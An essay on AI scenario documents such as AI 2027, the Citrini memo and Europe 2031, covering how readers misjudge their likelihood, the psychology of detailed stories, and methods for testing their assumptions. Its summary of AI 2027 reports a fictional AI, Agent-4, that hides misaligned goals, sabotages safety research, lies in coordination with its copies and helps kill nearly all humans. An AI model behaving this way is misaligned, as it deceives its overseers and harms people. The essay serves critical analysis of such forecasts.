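# AI scenario narratives: how they mislead forecasters and policymakers, and how to test them

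## What AI scenario documents are and what they claim

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with or without a stated probability. Military planners have long used scenarios. Since 2025 a newer kind has reached a wide public, in stories that give dates for what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to jobs, markets, governments and security within a few years. The best known, *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional AI company month by month, and in one of its two endings nearly every human is dead by mid-2030. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a 7,000-word memo in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) push the economy into a deflationary slump by 2028. In the next 24 hours the S&P 500 lost more than 1 per cent and IBM's shares had their worst fall in 25 years, according to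 a column in The Business Times, *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is*.

How to judge an AI scenario document depends on what it claims, which can be hard to tell because the same figure can appear in a scenario, a forecast or a stress test. The Citrini memo, for example, has unemployment reaching 10.2 per cent by June 2028. The memo is a compressed scenario narrative, a single dated story that fits large social changes into a few years and a few causes, and the figure is part of that story. A statement that unemployment has a 5 per cent chance of passing 10 per cent by that month would be a forecast, a claim about the future with a probability or range attached, which can be checked against what happens. One outcome is weak evidence about the accuracy of a 5 per cent forecast, but if thirty out of a hundred such forecasts came true, that would be strong evidence that 5 per cent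 was too low. A regulator who asks whether a bank would survive unemployment of 10.2 per cent is running a stress test, an exercise that examines what would happen under severe conditions without claiming that they are likely.

### What different documents claim

*AI 2027* reads like a thriller, but the AI Futures Project, the small non-profit that wrote it, offered it as a forecast. On the scenario's website, the group calls the story its best guess and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". It later described the story in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* as a "descriptive forecast". It is therefore fair to check the dated claims against what happened, and to ask whether the probabilities behind them were reasonable at the time.

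That test does not work on the Citrini memo, which calls itself a scenario and expressly denies being a prediction. Unemployment of 4 per cent in June 2028 would therefore not prove it wrong. Critics can still check the mechanism, but they need an economic model to test whether job losses on the scale described would produce a slump on the scale described.

Europe 2031 (2026) differs again because it uses its story to argue for a policy. Most details of such a story could come true and the policy could still be pointless, so it is important to examine which assumptions the policy needs, how likely they are to all hold, and whether the policy would still be worth having if one of them failed.

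AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, recommends a course of action. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, calls it "a wish list, a positive vision, a road map" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan assumes that the American government makes only good choices, but has every other government follow its own interests. Evidence that Washington is unlikely to behave so well therefore doesn't refute the plan, but evidence that Beijing would reject the deal at its centre would seriously weaken it, because China's acceptance is a prediction.

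Governments tend to want a scenario set, which is several contrasting scenarios built together so that a plan can be tested against each. Nobody expects any one of them to come true, so scoring each for accuracy is not useful. A set is flawed if its scenarios are too similar or if it leaves out awkward ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends that policymakers treat AI forecasts in much the same way. It points out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on the odds of one, and that they choose cases that are plausible, consequential and demanding. This is sensible, but it still involves probability, because "plausible" is a rough judgement of likelihood and a ministry that cannot prepare for everything has to make that judgement.

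### The story of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario, What 2026 Looks Like, which got a fair amount right, including American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote their material to make it readable. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which participants act for governments and companies) and comments from more than 100 people.

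The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help. China brings its research together around a company called DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a "superhuman coder", meaning it can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The company's algorithmic progress reaches four times the unaided human pace that month, ten times in June and fifty times in September, when Agent-4 arrives.

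In AI 2027, an AI system called Agent-4 develops goals in training that differ from the ones its makers specified, and it secretly sabotages research that might reveal this. The company's safety team gathers only circumstantial evidence. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and a joint committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is two months behind.

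The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, the successor makes itself indispensable to the American government and military, and in 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange a sham peace between their countries. In mid-2030, the replacement they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and Agent-4 at first stays in use. Engineers cut the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, catch the copies in contradictory lies, and only then shut the system down and build more transparent ones. The delay is short. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, and a treaty with China follows in July. Humans remain in control, but that control rests with a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

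Readers easily miss the difference between the two endings. The AI Futures Project explains that the race ending is what seemed most plausible to the authors. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show what they thought was the most likely way for humans to keep control from the same starting point, and they note that it is not a recommendation. Anyone who cites the slowdown ending's July 2028 treaty as the authors' prediction or proposal has misread them.

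### How likely the authors thought it was

The year in the title is a mode, the single most likely year. It can be far from the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, an invented forecast might give an event a 5 per cent chance of happening before 2027, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, 8 per cent in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the chance that the event has happened by the end of 2027 is only 23 per cent.

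When AI 2027 came out, its timeline was already faster than Kokotajlo's median forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that between the summer of 2024 and publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the point at which AI research done by AI feeds on itself) had moved from 2027 to 2028. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept the original dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and, Alexander adds, because changing them would have been annoying. He suggests that readers think of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, that means about a one in five chance of events moving at this pace or faster, without accounting for whether specific plot events happen, such as China stealing the weights or the committee voting a particular way.

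The website also describes the forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, since the early part mostly extends existing trends. *AI 2027* says the climb during 2027, from systems that can mostly do a research engineer's job to systems that beat humans at everything, could plausibly go five times slower or faster, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. It gives no probability for the story as a whole. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described a trade-off between detail and plausibility. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were worth spelling out even when a particular one was unlikely.

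A reader who went looking could have found all this in April 2025. The front page said "best guess", and the authors did not add a note there until 22 November 2025. The note said that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat longer.

Their dates then moved, mostly later. In July 2025, changes to the forecasting model behind the scenario delayed its median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half. Lifland's personal median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts in all areas, moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, where it remained in January 2026. By August 2026 the group's timelines had shortened slightly, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

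Newspapers made the slippage in the forecasts look bigger than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters complain that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others compared the old mode with new medians. Lifland's median moved four years, from 2031 to 2035, but measuring from the old mode of 2027 makes the change eight years. The forecasters concede that the mistake was easy to make because they had not displayed the old medians very prominently. That seems right, and it is hard to put all the blame on journalists, since the website was named after the mode.

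### How readers took it

Within a fortnight of AI 2027's publication, Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed the scenario on a podcast for a legal and policy audience (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). The transcript's second headline includes the phrase "The Forecast for 2027", which gives the modal year but not the medians.

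Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus cites this as a sign of the scenario's reach. He names no decision that followed from Vance's reading, so this isn't evidence that the scenario influenced policy.

Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, not science, and objected that it gave no odds for the steps in its story or for other ways things could go. He argued that multiplying the probabilities of many unlikely steps leaves almost no chance that the whole story happens. How fair that calculation is depends on whether the steps are independent and whether the conclusion needs all of them. He overstates his case when he writes that no other scenario is on offer, since his own footnote mentions a second ending. But he also read the technical appendix on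 coding, found it thoughtful, and noticed that only one of its three forecasts put the chance of a superhuman coder by 2027 as high as 50 per cent. His strongest point is that the story doesn't convey this doubt, and Alexander's launch post lends that complaint some support.

### "A scenario, not a prediction"

AI 2027 at least accepts that it is a forecast. The Citrini memo declines to, and The Business Times column is mostly an attack on that refusal. The columnist allows that the memo may be right in broad strokes, but objects that the "scenario" label creates room to make improbable claims without having to defend them vigorously.

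In practice the label works unevenly. If the slump comes, people will remember who described it. If it does not, the authors never said it would. Meanwhile readers respond to the content and not to the disclaimer: the column describes investors selling as though the imagined future had already arrived. (Markets fall for many reasons, and the timing alone does not show how much of that day's loss the memo caused.)

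Citrini's defence was that an underexplored risk needs describing. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly say they wrote their own work because hardly anyone had tried to set out a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. This is a good argument, within limits, and the AI Futures Project has an example that supports it. While drafting Plan A, the team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. They added a crash programme for verification to the earlier years of the scenario and changed their actual policy priorities as a result. They might never have noticed the problem if they had only argued for a treaty in the abstract.

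The same post describes a drawback of the form. A story has to pick one path, and it would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalises AGI. So the narrative cannot show which parts its authors are sure of, or which parts the conclusion depends on. Footnotes and supplements can show this, and AI 2027 has plenty of both.

The need to describe neglected risks justifies writing down a mechanism, but it is a weaker justification for a figure like 10.2 per cent. If the authors derived the figure from something, they should show the derivation, because that is the useful part. If they did not derive it, the decimal place only makes the story feel like data. Authors who disclaim a probability also can't support any conclusion that depends on one. They can fairly ask a bank whether it would survive the slump, but to tell it to sell its software shares they would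 need some view of how likely the slump is.

### Writing down the claim

Before considering whether the story is believable, a review should therefore briefly record what the document claims, over what horizon, with what stated probability, who wrote it and what decision they meant it to inform. The entries should come from the authors' own words, with dates, because press accounts drop the qualifications that matter here. If the authors don't state something, the entry should be "none stated". The record should include the authors' interests as well as their credentials. For AI 2027, the AI Futures Project lists Jonas Vollmer as its chief operating officer. He helped run the tabletop exercises and also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, a fund that Astral Codex Ten describes as an early investor in Anthropic. A reader in government would want to know this, although it does not show bias.

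| Item | AI 2027, as published in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Claim | A forecast in story form. The race ending is the authors' best guess; the slowdown ending shows how humans might keep control from the same starting point. |
| Horizon | Mid-2025 to 2030, with a glimpse of 2035. Superhuman coder in March 2027, superintelligence in December 2027 (race ending). |
| Stated probability | None for the whole story. 2027 was the modal year; medians ran from 2028 (Kokotajlo) to the early 2030s. Alexander: "80th percentile fast". |
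| Authors | Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. One senior colleague has a tie to an investor in Anthropic. |
| Intended decision | None stated. The authors disclaim any recommendation, ask for debate and offer prizes for rival scenarios. |

AI 2027 was not written to support export controls, a research pause or a larger defence budget, so anyone who cites it for one of those in a briefing to officials has to supply the rest of the argument.

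## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more probable, because every event in it has to happen. Yet added detail often makes a story more convincing, and psychologists have found several reasons for this. Most of their experiments used students and a few lines of text, so it is unclear how far the results apply to an official reading a long report.

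### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge several events together to be more probable than one of them alone. This judgment must be wrong because every future that contains both events A and B also contains B, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule on 115 professionals at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur, both in 1983. The geometric mean, which limits the pull of a few very high answers, was 0.14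 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. On average, participants therefore rated the longer story more than three times as likely as an event it contains.

The gap was smaller for a question about oil. Forecasters at the congress put a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 per cent. Students also rated the more detailed event as more likely. Half of a group of 245 undergraduates in British Columbia gave an average probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half gave an average of 3.1 per cent to an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

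In each pair the added event supplies a cause, and this seems to explain much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman described to 115 students a man picked at random from a health survey. Asked which was more probable, 58 per cent chose "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "he has had a heart attack". When the question was changed so that the man over 55 was a different, unrelated man, only 29 per cent of a new group made the error.

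Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Another 171 students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked what the police might conclude. Among students whose list said only that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure was 50 per cent among those whose list said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, is fairly likely itself and would not have come to mind unprompted.

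*AI 2027* includes motives like this at its turning points. Agent-4 has goals to hide, and the committee has a Chinese rival close behind. Few readers would have thought of these reasons unaided, and they may be good ones. They make each turn easier to accept, but they are also extra conditions that must hold for the story to come true, and readers are likely to mistake them for support.

People can also easily answer the wrong question. It is easier to judge how likely a slump would be if AI agents replaced large numbers of workers than to judge how likely it is that the agents will replace the workers and a slump will follow. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people have the first, higher probability in mind when they estimate the second, and so overestimate it. They add that people who judge probability by imagining stories tend to overestimate a plan's chance of success, because a plan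 can succeed through a series of likely steps but fail in many ways that are each unlikely. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4's scheme succeeds step by step. It could have failed through an early audit, an engineer's lucky guess or a fault in one of its copies, though these would make less compelling stories.

### When the extra detail is right to persuade

The Istanbul result shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which answer was wrong. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and forecasters asked only about diplomatic relations may not have considered that an invasion could cause them to break down. In that case, 0.14 per cent was too low, and the longer question reminded the other group of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this by describing the fallacy as one symptom of a wider tendency to overestimate events that fit a mental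 picture, to underestimate events that do not, or both.

Someone whose estimate goes up after reading a scenario should keep the increase if the story revealed a route to the outcome that they had overlooked, but they should apply it to the broad outcome. The particular story, with its dates and named companies, is still less likely than the broad outcome.

Neglecting unlikely scenarios can be dangerous. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on the use of fictional scenarios in security policy, recall that American agencies had warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson also describe Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that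 state and federal authorities would come into conflict. Simply stating that smallpox is dangerous would hardly have exposed either problem, and both were worth fixing even if an attack was improbable.

### Explaining and imagining an outcome

A story can also make its ending seem more likely by getting people to think about how it would come about. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Also asking students to explain the result made no difference. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation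 to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record, so the effect does not extend to every judgement.

Other researchers found the same effect with psychiatric case histories, sporting events and social theories. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed this work and argued that people who explain an outcome temporarily assume that it is true and then check how well it accounts for the evidence. While doing so, they look less hard for evidence that points to other outcomes. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it. Reading a month-by-month scenario is such a task, because readers have to assume that the events of August 2027 happened in order to follow those of September.

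Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, showed that a story can seem likely even when the evidence doesn't favour it. They gave 307 students details about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, balanced so that there was no relationship between taking risks and doing the job well. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. On a scale from –1 to 1, the first group put the correlation at 0.65 and the second at –0.17. Students who explained nothing put it at 0.32. The two groups that gave explanations were about equally confident in their answers.

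Hirt and Markman also ran an experiment on a question closer to a real forecast. In May and June 1993, they recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball and gave them 15 minutes with scouting reports on the seven teams in one division. A control group put the chance that the Montreal Expos would win the division at 46 per cent on average. People who first explained in writing how the Expos might have won put it at 69 per cent. The effect was weaker among those who scored higher on a test of baseball knowledge.

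Readers have little relevant knowledge to draw on when a scenario describes something new. In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2023) studied how people form beliefs about unfamiliar risks, starting from surveys they ran about Covid in 2020. In their model, when a person thinks about an event, recalling some memories makes others less likely to come to mind. Because nobody remembers an AI takeover, a vivid account of one may be among the few things that come to mind when an official estimates its probability, though the Covid surveys did not test this.

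### Splitting an event into parts

Some reports list many ways one event could happen. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in 1994, predicts that such a list will also make the event seem more likely. According to the theory, people judge an event's probability from how it is described, and they usually find more support for a description that spells out the ways it could happen than for one that leaves them implicit.

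Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford undergraduates about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged the probability that a death was due to natural causes gave an average of 58 per cent. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22, 18 and 33 per cent add up to 73. For unnatural causes, the average was 32 per cent when students judged them as a whole, but the separate averages for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes add up to 53.

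This differs from the conjunction fallacy because the parts are alternatives. Heart disease and cancer do not both have to happen, so listing them should leave the total unchanged. Unpacking can make estimates more or less accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so listing those causes brought the students closer to the truth, while listing the unnatural ones took them further from it. Similarly, a government report with separate chapters on AI-enabled pandemics, cyberattacks, coups and market crashes might correct a complacent reader or further alarm one who was already too worried, and the reader's estimate would rise in both cases.

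### Absorption in the story

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied "transportation", their term for a reader's absorption in a story. In four experiments published in 2000, students read short stories and answered questions about how absorbed they had been and what they believed. The more absorbed they were, the more their beliefs about the real world agreed with the story. In one experiment, with 69 students, more absorbed readers also picked out fewer passages that seemed false to them.

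Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who already agree with a story may get absorbed in it more easily. In the last experiment, however, Green and Brock used instructions to make some readers less absorbed, and these readers' beliefs moved less towards the story. It generally made no difference whether they labelled a story as fact or fiction. If this carries over to AI scenarios, a notice saying "this is a scenario, not a prediction" will do little to protect an absorbed reader from being persuaded.

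### Forecasting with ready-made scenarios

One remedy might be to give people an optimistic and a pessimistic story together, so that neither dominates. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tried this with 68 business students completing a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw charts of 20 weeks of demand for six mobile phones and tablets, forecast the next week's demand and decided how many units to make. One group had only the charts. The other groups also had two short scenarios for each product, one optimistic and one pessimistic, written in either mild or strong language.

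The researchers had generated the charts from random variation around a constant 125 units, so they knew the best possible forecast. On average, students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units, those with mild scenarios by 24.3, and those with strong scenarios by 23.4. Ordinary forecasting software missed it by 10.7. The groups with scenarios also made worse production decisions, and would have met slightly less of the demand and sold fewer units.

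People who extend a chart by eye tend to give too much weight to the latest observation. The students with scenarios did this more, which seems to be why the scenarios made their forecasts worse. When demand varied little, each unit by which the last observation exceeded the average was associated with about 1.1 units of extra error without scenarios and 1.5 units with them. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students paid attention to whichever scenario agreed with the latest movement and discounted the other. Similarly, a minister who reads a hopeful and a gloomy AI scenario in the same week as a large round of redundancies could give too much weight to the gloomy one.

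The scenarios also did not make students more aware of uncertainty. Nearly everyone in all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand could vary. Yet the students who had scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts, so a reader's feeling that a scenario helped is poor evidence that it did.

Earlier experiments on overconfidence had given mixed results. Goodwin and colleagues cite one from 1987 in which optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios made forecasters more confident but no more accurate. In a separate study by Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), people forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that a given scenario came true. Some saw only that scenario, while others also saw an opposing one. Those who saw both were more confident in their forecasts.

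All of this is about people who were given finished scenarios. In planning exercises, including those Philip Tetlock has studied, participants are asked to do much more with them.

### From students to officials

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how reading *AI 2027*, the Citrini memo or any similar document changes a reader's probability estimates. The claim that these stories mislead officials is therefore inferred from older research on other subjects.

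The Istanbul forecasters are the nearest match to the forecasters and policymakers who read AI scenarios. They were professionals, but each version of their question was a single sentence, and the answers were all well below 1 per cent. The baseball volunteers knew their subject and read for a quarter of an hour. The other participants were mainly undergraduates, and the scenarios in the Bilkent experiment were a paragraph each. Tversky and Kahneman warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates do not show how common the fallacy is in ordinary life.

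Training in statistics may protect officials less than they expect. Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem describes a woman who is outspoken and was a student activist, then asks how likely it is that she is a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Doctoral students in decision science did much the same as novices when they judged only one of the two statements. They did better only when the statements appeared together in a form that made it plain that the second can't be more likely than the first. An official reading a single scenario is in the harder position, with no shorter claim to compare it with. Knowledge of the subject does seem to help, as it did for volunteers who knew baseball well, but few officials know AI that well.

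A scenario's length could make it seem more or less likely. A long report keeps the reader within its assumptions for hours and supplies many more causes and motives. But it also has room for footnotes and gives the reader time to think of objections, and officials have colleagues who may disagree. Montgomery and Nelson expect more detailed and vivid AI scenarios to seem more likely, and think policymakers are vulnerable to this effect. They add that frightening scenarios can make people neglect probability altogether. Most of their support comes from the same kind of psychology, but they also note that 90 per cent of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND in 1960 assumed a highly unlikely surprise attack on the United States. This shows that experts can focus on one dramatic case and neglect others, but not that they do so because the case is detailed.

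### Safeguards for a reader

The easiest precaution is to write down a probability for the outcome before reading. For the Citrini memo, this might be the chance that American unemployment exceeds 10 per cent in June 2028, whatever the cause. If the estimate has doubled by the last page, the reader can ask which new fact or argument justifies the change. The evidence for this method is indirect, and nobody seems to have tested it on long scenarios. Hirt and Markman cite a 1994 experiment by Koehler in which people who came up with their own hypotheses before making predictions considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who only evaluated a hypothesis they had been given. An ill-informed first guess can also become an anchor, and someone who has never considered the danger may start far too low.

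The evidence is better for asking about the parts separately and in whole numbers. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In the original version, 65 per cent of students gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because everyone in it also belongs to the first. The error rate fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25 per cent when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 per cent with both changes.

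The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used results like these to argue that many supposed biases disappear when questions use frequencies, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Most of the errors in the health survey disappeared this way, so using frequencies may be a useful remedy. The methods that Tversky and Kahneman tried on the Linda problem, such as spelling out the argument or turning the question into a bet, worked much less well.

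A reader of the Citrini memo could imagine 100 futures consistent with what is known today, then estimate how many of them have unemployment passing 10 per cent by June 2028, and how many of those have AI agents as the main cause. If the first number is six, the second cannot be higher, and the number that match the memo's full story, which also requires a particular chain of events, must be lower still. These futures are imagined, unlike the men in a health survey, and the exercise does not make the estimate of six accurate. But it lets the reader compare the short claim with the long one, a comparison almost never included in a scenario.

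Writing a rival story takes more effort, and the rival has to be plausible. In the baseball experiment, people who explained an Expos victory and then a St Louis Cardinals victory put the Expos' chance at 45 per cent, almost exactly the control group's figure. The estimate was also 45 per cent when participants chose the second team themselves, and 51 per cent when it was the Chicago Cubs. It stayed at 64 per cent when the second team was the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win. A plausible rival to the Citrini memo might describe firms taking years to reorganise around AI agents and cheaper services raising demand for other work, with dates and figures as specific as the memo's own.

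Reading a rival scenario that someone else wrote may not be enough. The Bilkent students were given opposing scenarios and forecast worse than students given none, while the baseball fans had to write the second explanation themselves. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that writing made the difference. Goodwin and colleagues suggest having people write their own scenarios, or giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to separate groups, but their experiment tested neither.

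The second ending of *AI 2027* only partly substitutes for a rival scenario. It may reduce the bias toward the race ending, since Hirt and Markman found in a study of football predictions that even explaining a bigger win by the same team removed the bias caused by explaining a narrow win. But both endings share everything up to the committee's decision in October 2027. A rival scenario that tests the shared part has to diverge earlier, for example with an Agent-3 that codes superbly but speeds up research much less than fourfold.

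## Listing the assumptions and estimating the probability of the whole chain

To write a rival scenario, a reader has to list what must be true for each step of the original, because the original could have gone differently wherever one of these assumptions failed. A reader also needs this list to multiply the probabilities of the steps, as Marcus suggested for *AI 2027*.

### Two methods for finding assumptions

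James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet threat behind the Army's plans was disappearing. They described it in a 1993 report, and Dewar later wrote a book about it. A planner lists the assumptions behind an existing plan and looks for those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would overturn the plan or, for a scenario, the conclusion or policy drawn from it. It is vulnerable if a plausible event during the life of the plan would make it fail.

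The planner then chooses signposts, which are events or measurements that show whether an assumption is holding. Suppose a port is adding berths because it expects its biggest customer, a shipping line, to stay. News that the line is negotiating with another port would be a signpost. Offering the line a long contract would be a shaping action, which makes the assumption more likely to hold. Designing the berths so that other ships can use them would be a hedging action, which limits the damage if the assumption fails.

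American intelligence analysts learn a shorter method, the key assumptions check, from a government manual called *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). They write down their current conclusion and every premise it relies on, including unstated ones. They ask why each premise must be true and when it might not be, then keep only the premises the conclusion needs. The manual's example is the hunt for a sniper around Washington in October 2002, when investigators looked mainly for a lone white man in a white van. The attackers were a black man and a black teenager in a blue car.

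Planners and analysts use these methods on their own work, but a reader can adapt them to somebody else's scenario. The reader can mark each place where one event leads to another and write down what must be true for that to happen. For each of these assumptions, the reader can then note whether the authors argue for it, assert it without argument or never mention it, and check whether the conclusion would still hold if it were false.

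### The assumptions behind Europe 2031

*Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026), starts with real events in 2025 and turns into fiction in mid-2026. In 2027, criminals use a powerful open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in a wave of ransomware attacks, and the United States and China ban open weights for the most capable systems. By 2029 there is a severe shortage of compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on. The US government rations access by country, and American cloud companies halve most of Europe's allocation. Better-equipped foreign firms then outcompete European ones, French debt spirals, and in 2031 the US government moves to seize ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips.

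Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) argues that Europe can avoid this by making itself indispensable. It recommends building tens of gigawatts of compute in Europe, partly with American companies, on terms that guarantee access to frontier models. It also recommends a coalition of middle powers such as Canada and Japan, labour laws closer to Denmark's, more investment in robotics and industrial AI, and a positive vision to win over voters. The project's *About* page (2026) says that the story is not meant to be a prediction and that its exact dates and events are not the point. The compute recommendation is the most expensive, so its assumptions matter most.

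The ban on open models shows how the procedure works. For the ransomware attacks to lead to a ban, Washington and Beijing must both decide that open models do them more harm than good. The summary gives the attacks as the reason but does not explain why Beijing would give up a product that Chinese companies are good at. Without the ban, European firms could keep running open models on their own hardware, and the case for paying a high price for American models would depend on how much better they were. By contrast, the story's ending depends on the ultimatum over ASML, but the compute policy would make just as much sense without it.

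Frederike Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, did much of this work in July. Kaltheuner, who advises the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, had been to closed meetings about the scenario. She reports that within weeks the discussion had moved from how Europe could become sovereign to how it could get frontier models at any cost. She finds five premises in the scenario:

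- AI will transform society within years.
- Frontier models have a real and lasting lead.
- They enrich the companies that own them and those companies' home countries.
- They enrich the economies that use them.
- Europe can succeed in robotics and industrial AI.

She writes that all of these need to hold, which is too strict. European firms could gain from American models even if the companies selling them lost money, and a failure in robotics would leave other uses for the compute. The policy also relies on two assumptions outside her five, both of which she discusses elsewhere in the essay: that compute will be in very high demand, and that hosting more of it will protect Europe's access. The compute policy seems to need roughly these seven things:

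| What must be true | How the authors support it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes whole economies within a few years | They compare it to an industrial revolution at much higher speed | Europe has time to build gradually |
| The best models stay well ahead | AI is speeding up AI research, and rivals lack chips | Slightly older models will do |
| Open models cannot fill the gap | Washington and Beijing ban them in 2027 | Europe can run its own copies |
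| The best models earn their users more than they cost | The story shows economies without them falling behind | Access is not worth large concessions |
| Compute stays scarce | A detailed forecast of chip supply | Europe can buy compute later, probably for less |
| Washington is willing to cut Europe off | It rations access by country in 2029 | Europe needs less protection |
| Compute on European soil deters a cut-off | They expect foreign governments to "think twice" | Europe pays and remains exposed |

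### How well the assumptions hold up

Kaltheuner's main evidence against a lasting lead comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. By its measure, other models were one to two years behind the frontier in 2023–24 and are now three to four months behind on average. She concludes that the scenario depends on this trend breaking. This is a serious objection, but the length of the gap in months does not show how much it matters. If AI progress became twice as fast, a model four months behind would lack as much progress as one eight months behind does today. Her warning that benchmarks may be weak evidence of economic usefulness also applies to the evidence that the gap has narrowed.

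She thinks the policy depends most on how valuable frontier models are to the economies that use them, and that the authors never argue for that value. A better model is worth having only if the extra work it does is worth more than its extra price, which American suppliers would set. Neither side offers an estimate. A government could get one by having a few hundred firms do the same tasks with a frontier model and a cheaper open one, and it would probably learn more from this than from another scenario.

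The authors do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to her essay. One of them, Maximilian Negele, debated her four days before it came out on a podcast, Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, where she raised many of the same objections. Speaking only for himself, Negele said the authors did not want American companies to build all the compute. He thought that anyone should build it, but that European companies lack a business model for doing so at the required scale, and that American data centres in Europe are better than none.

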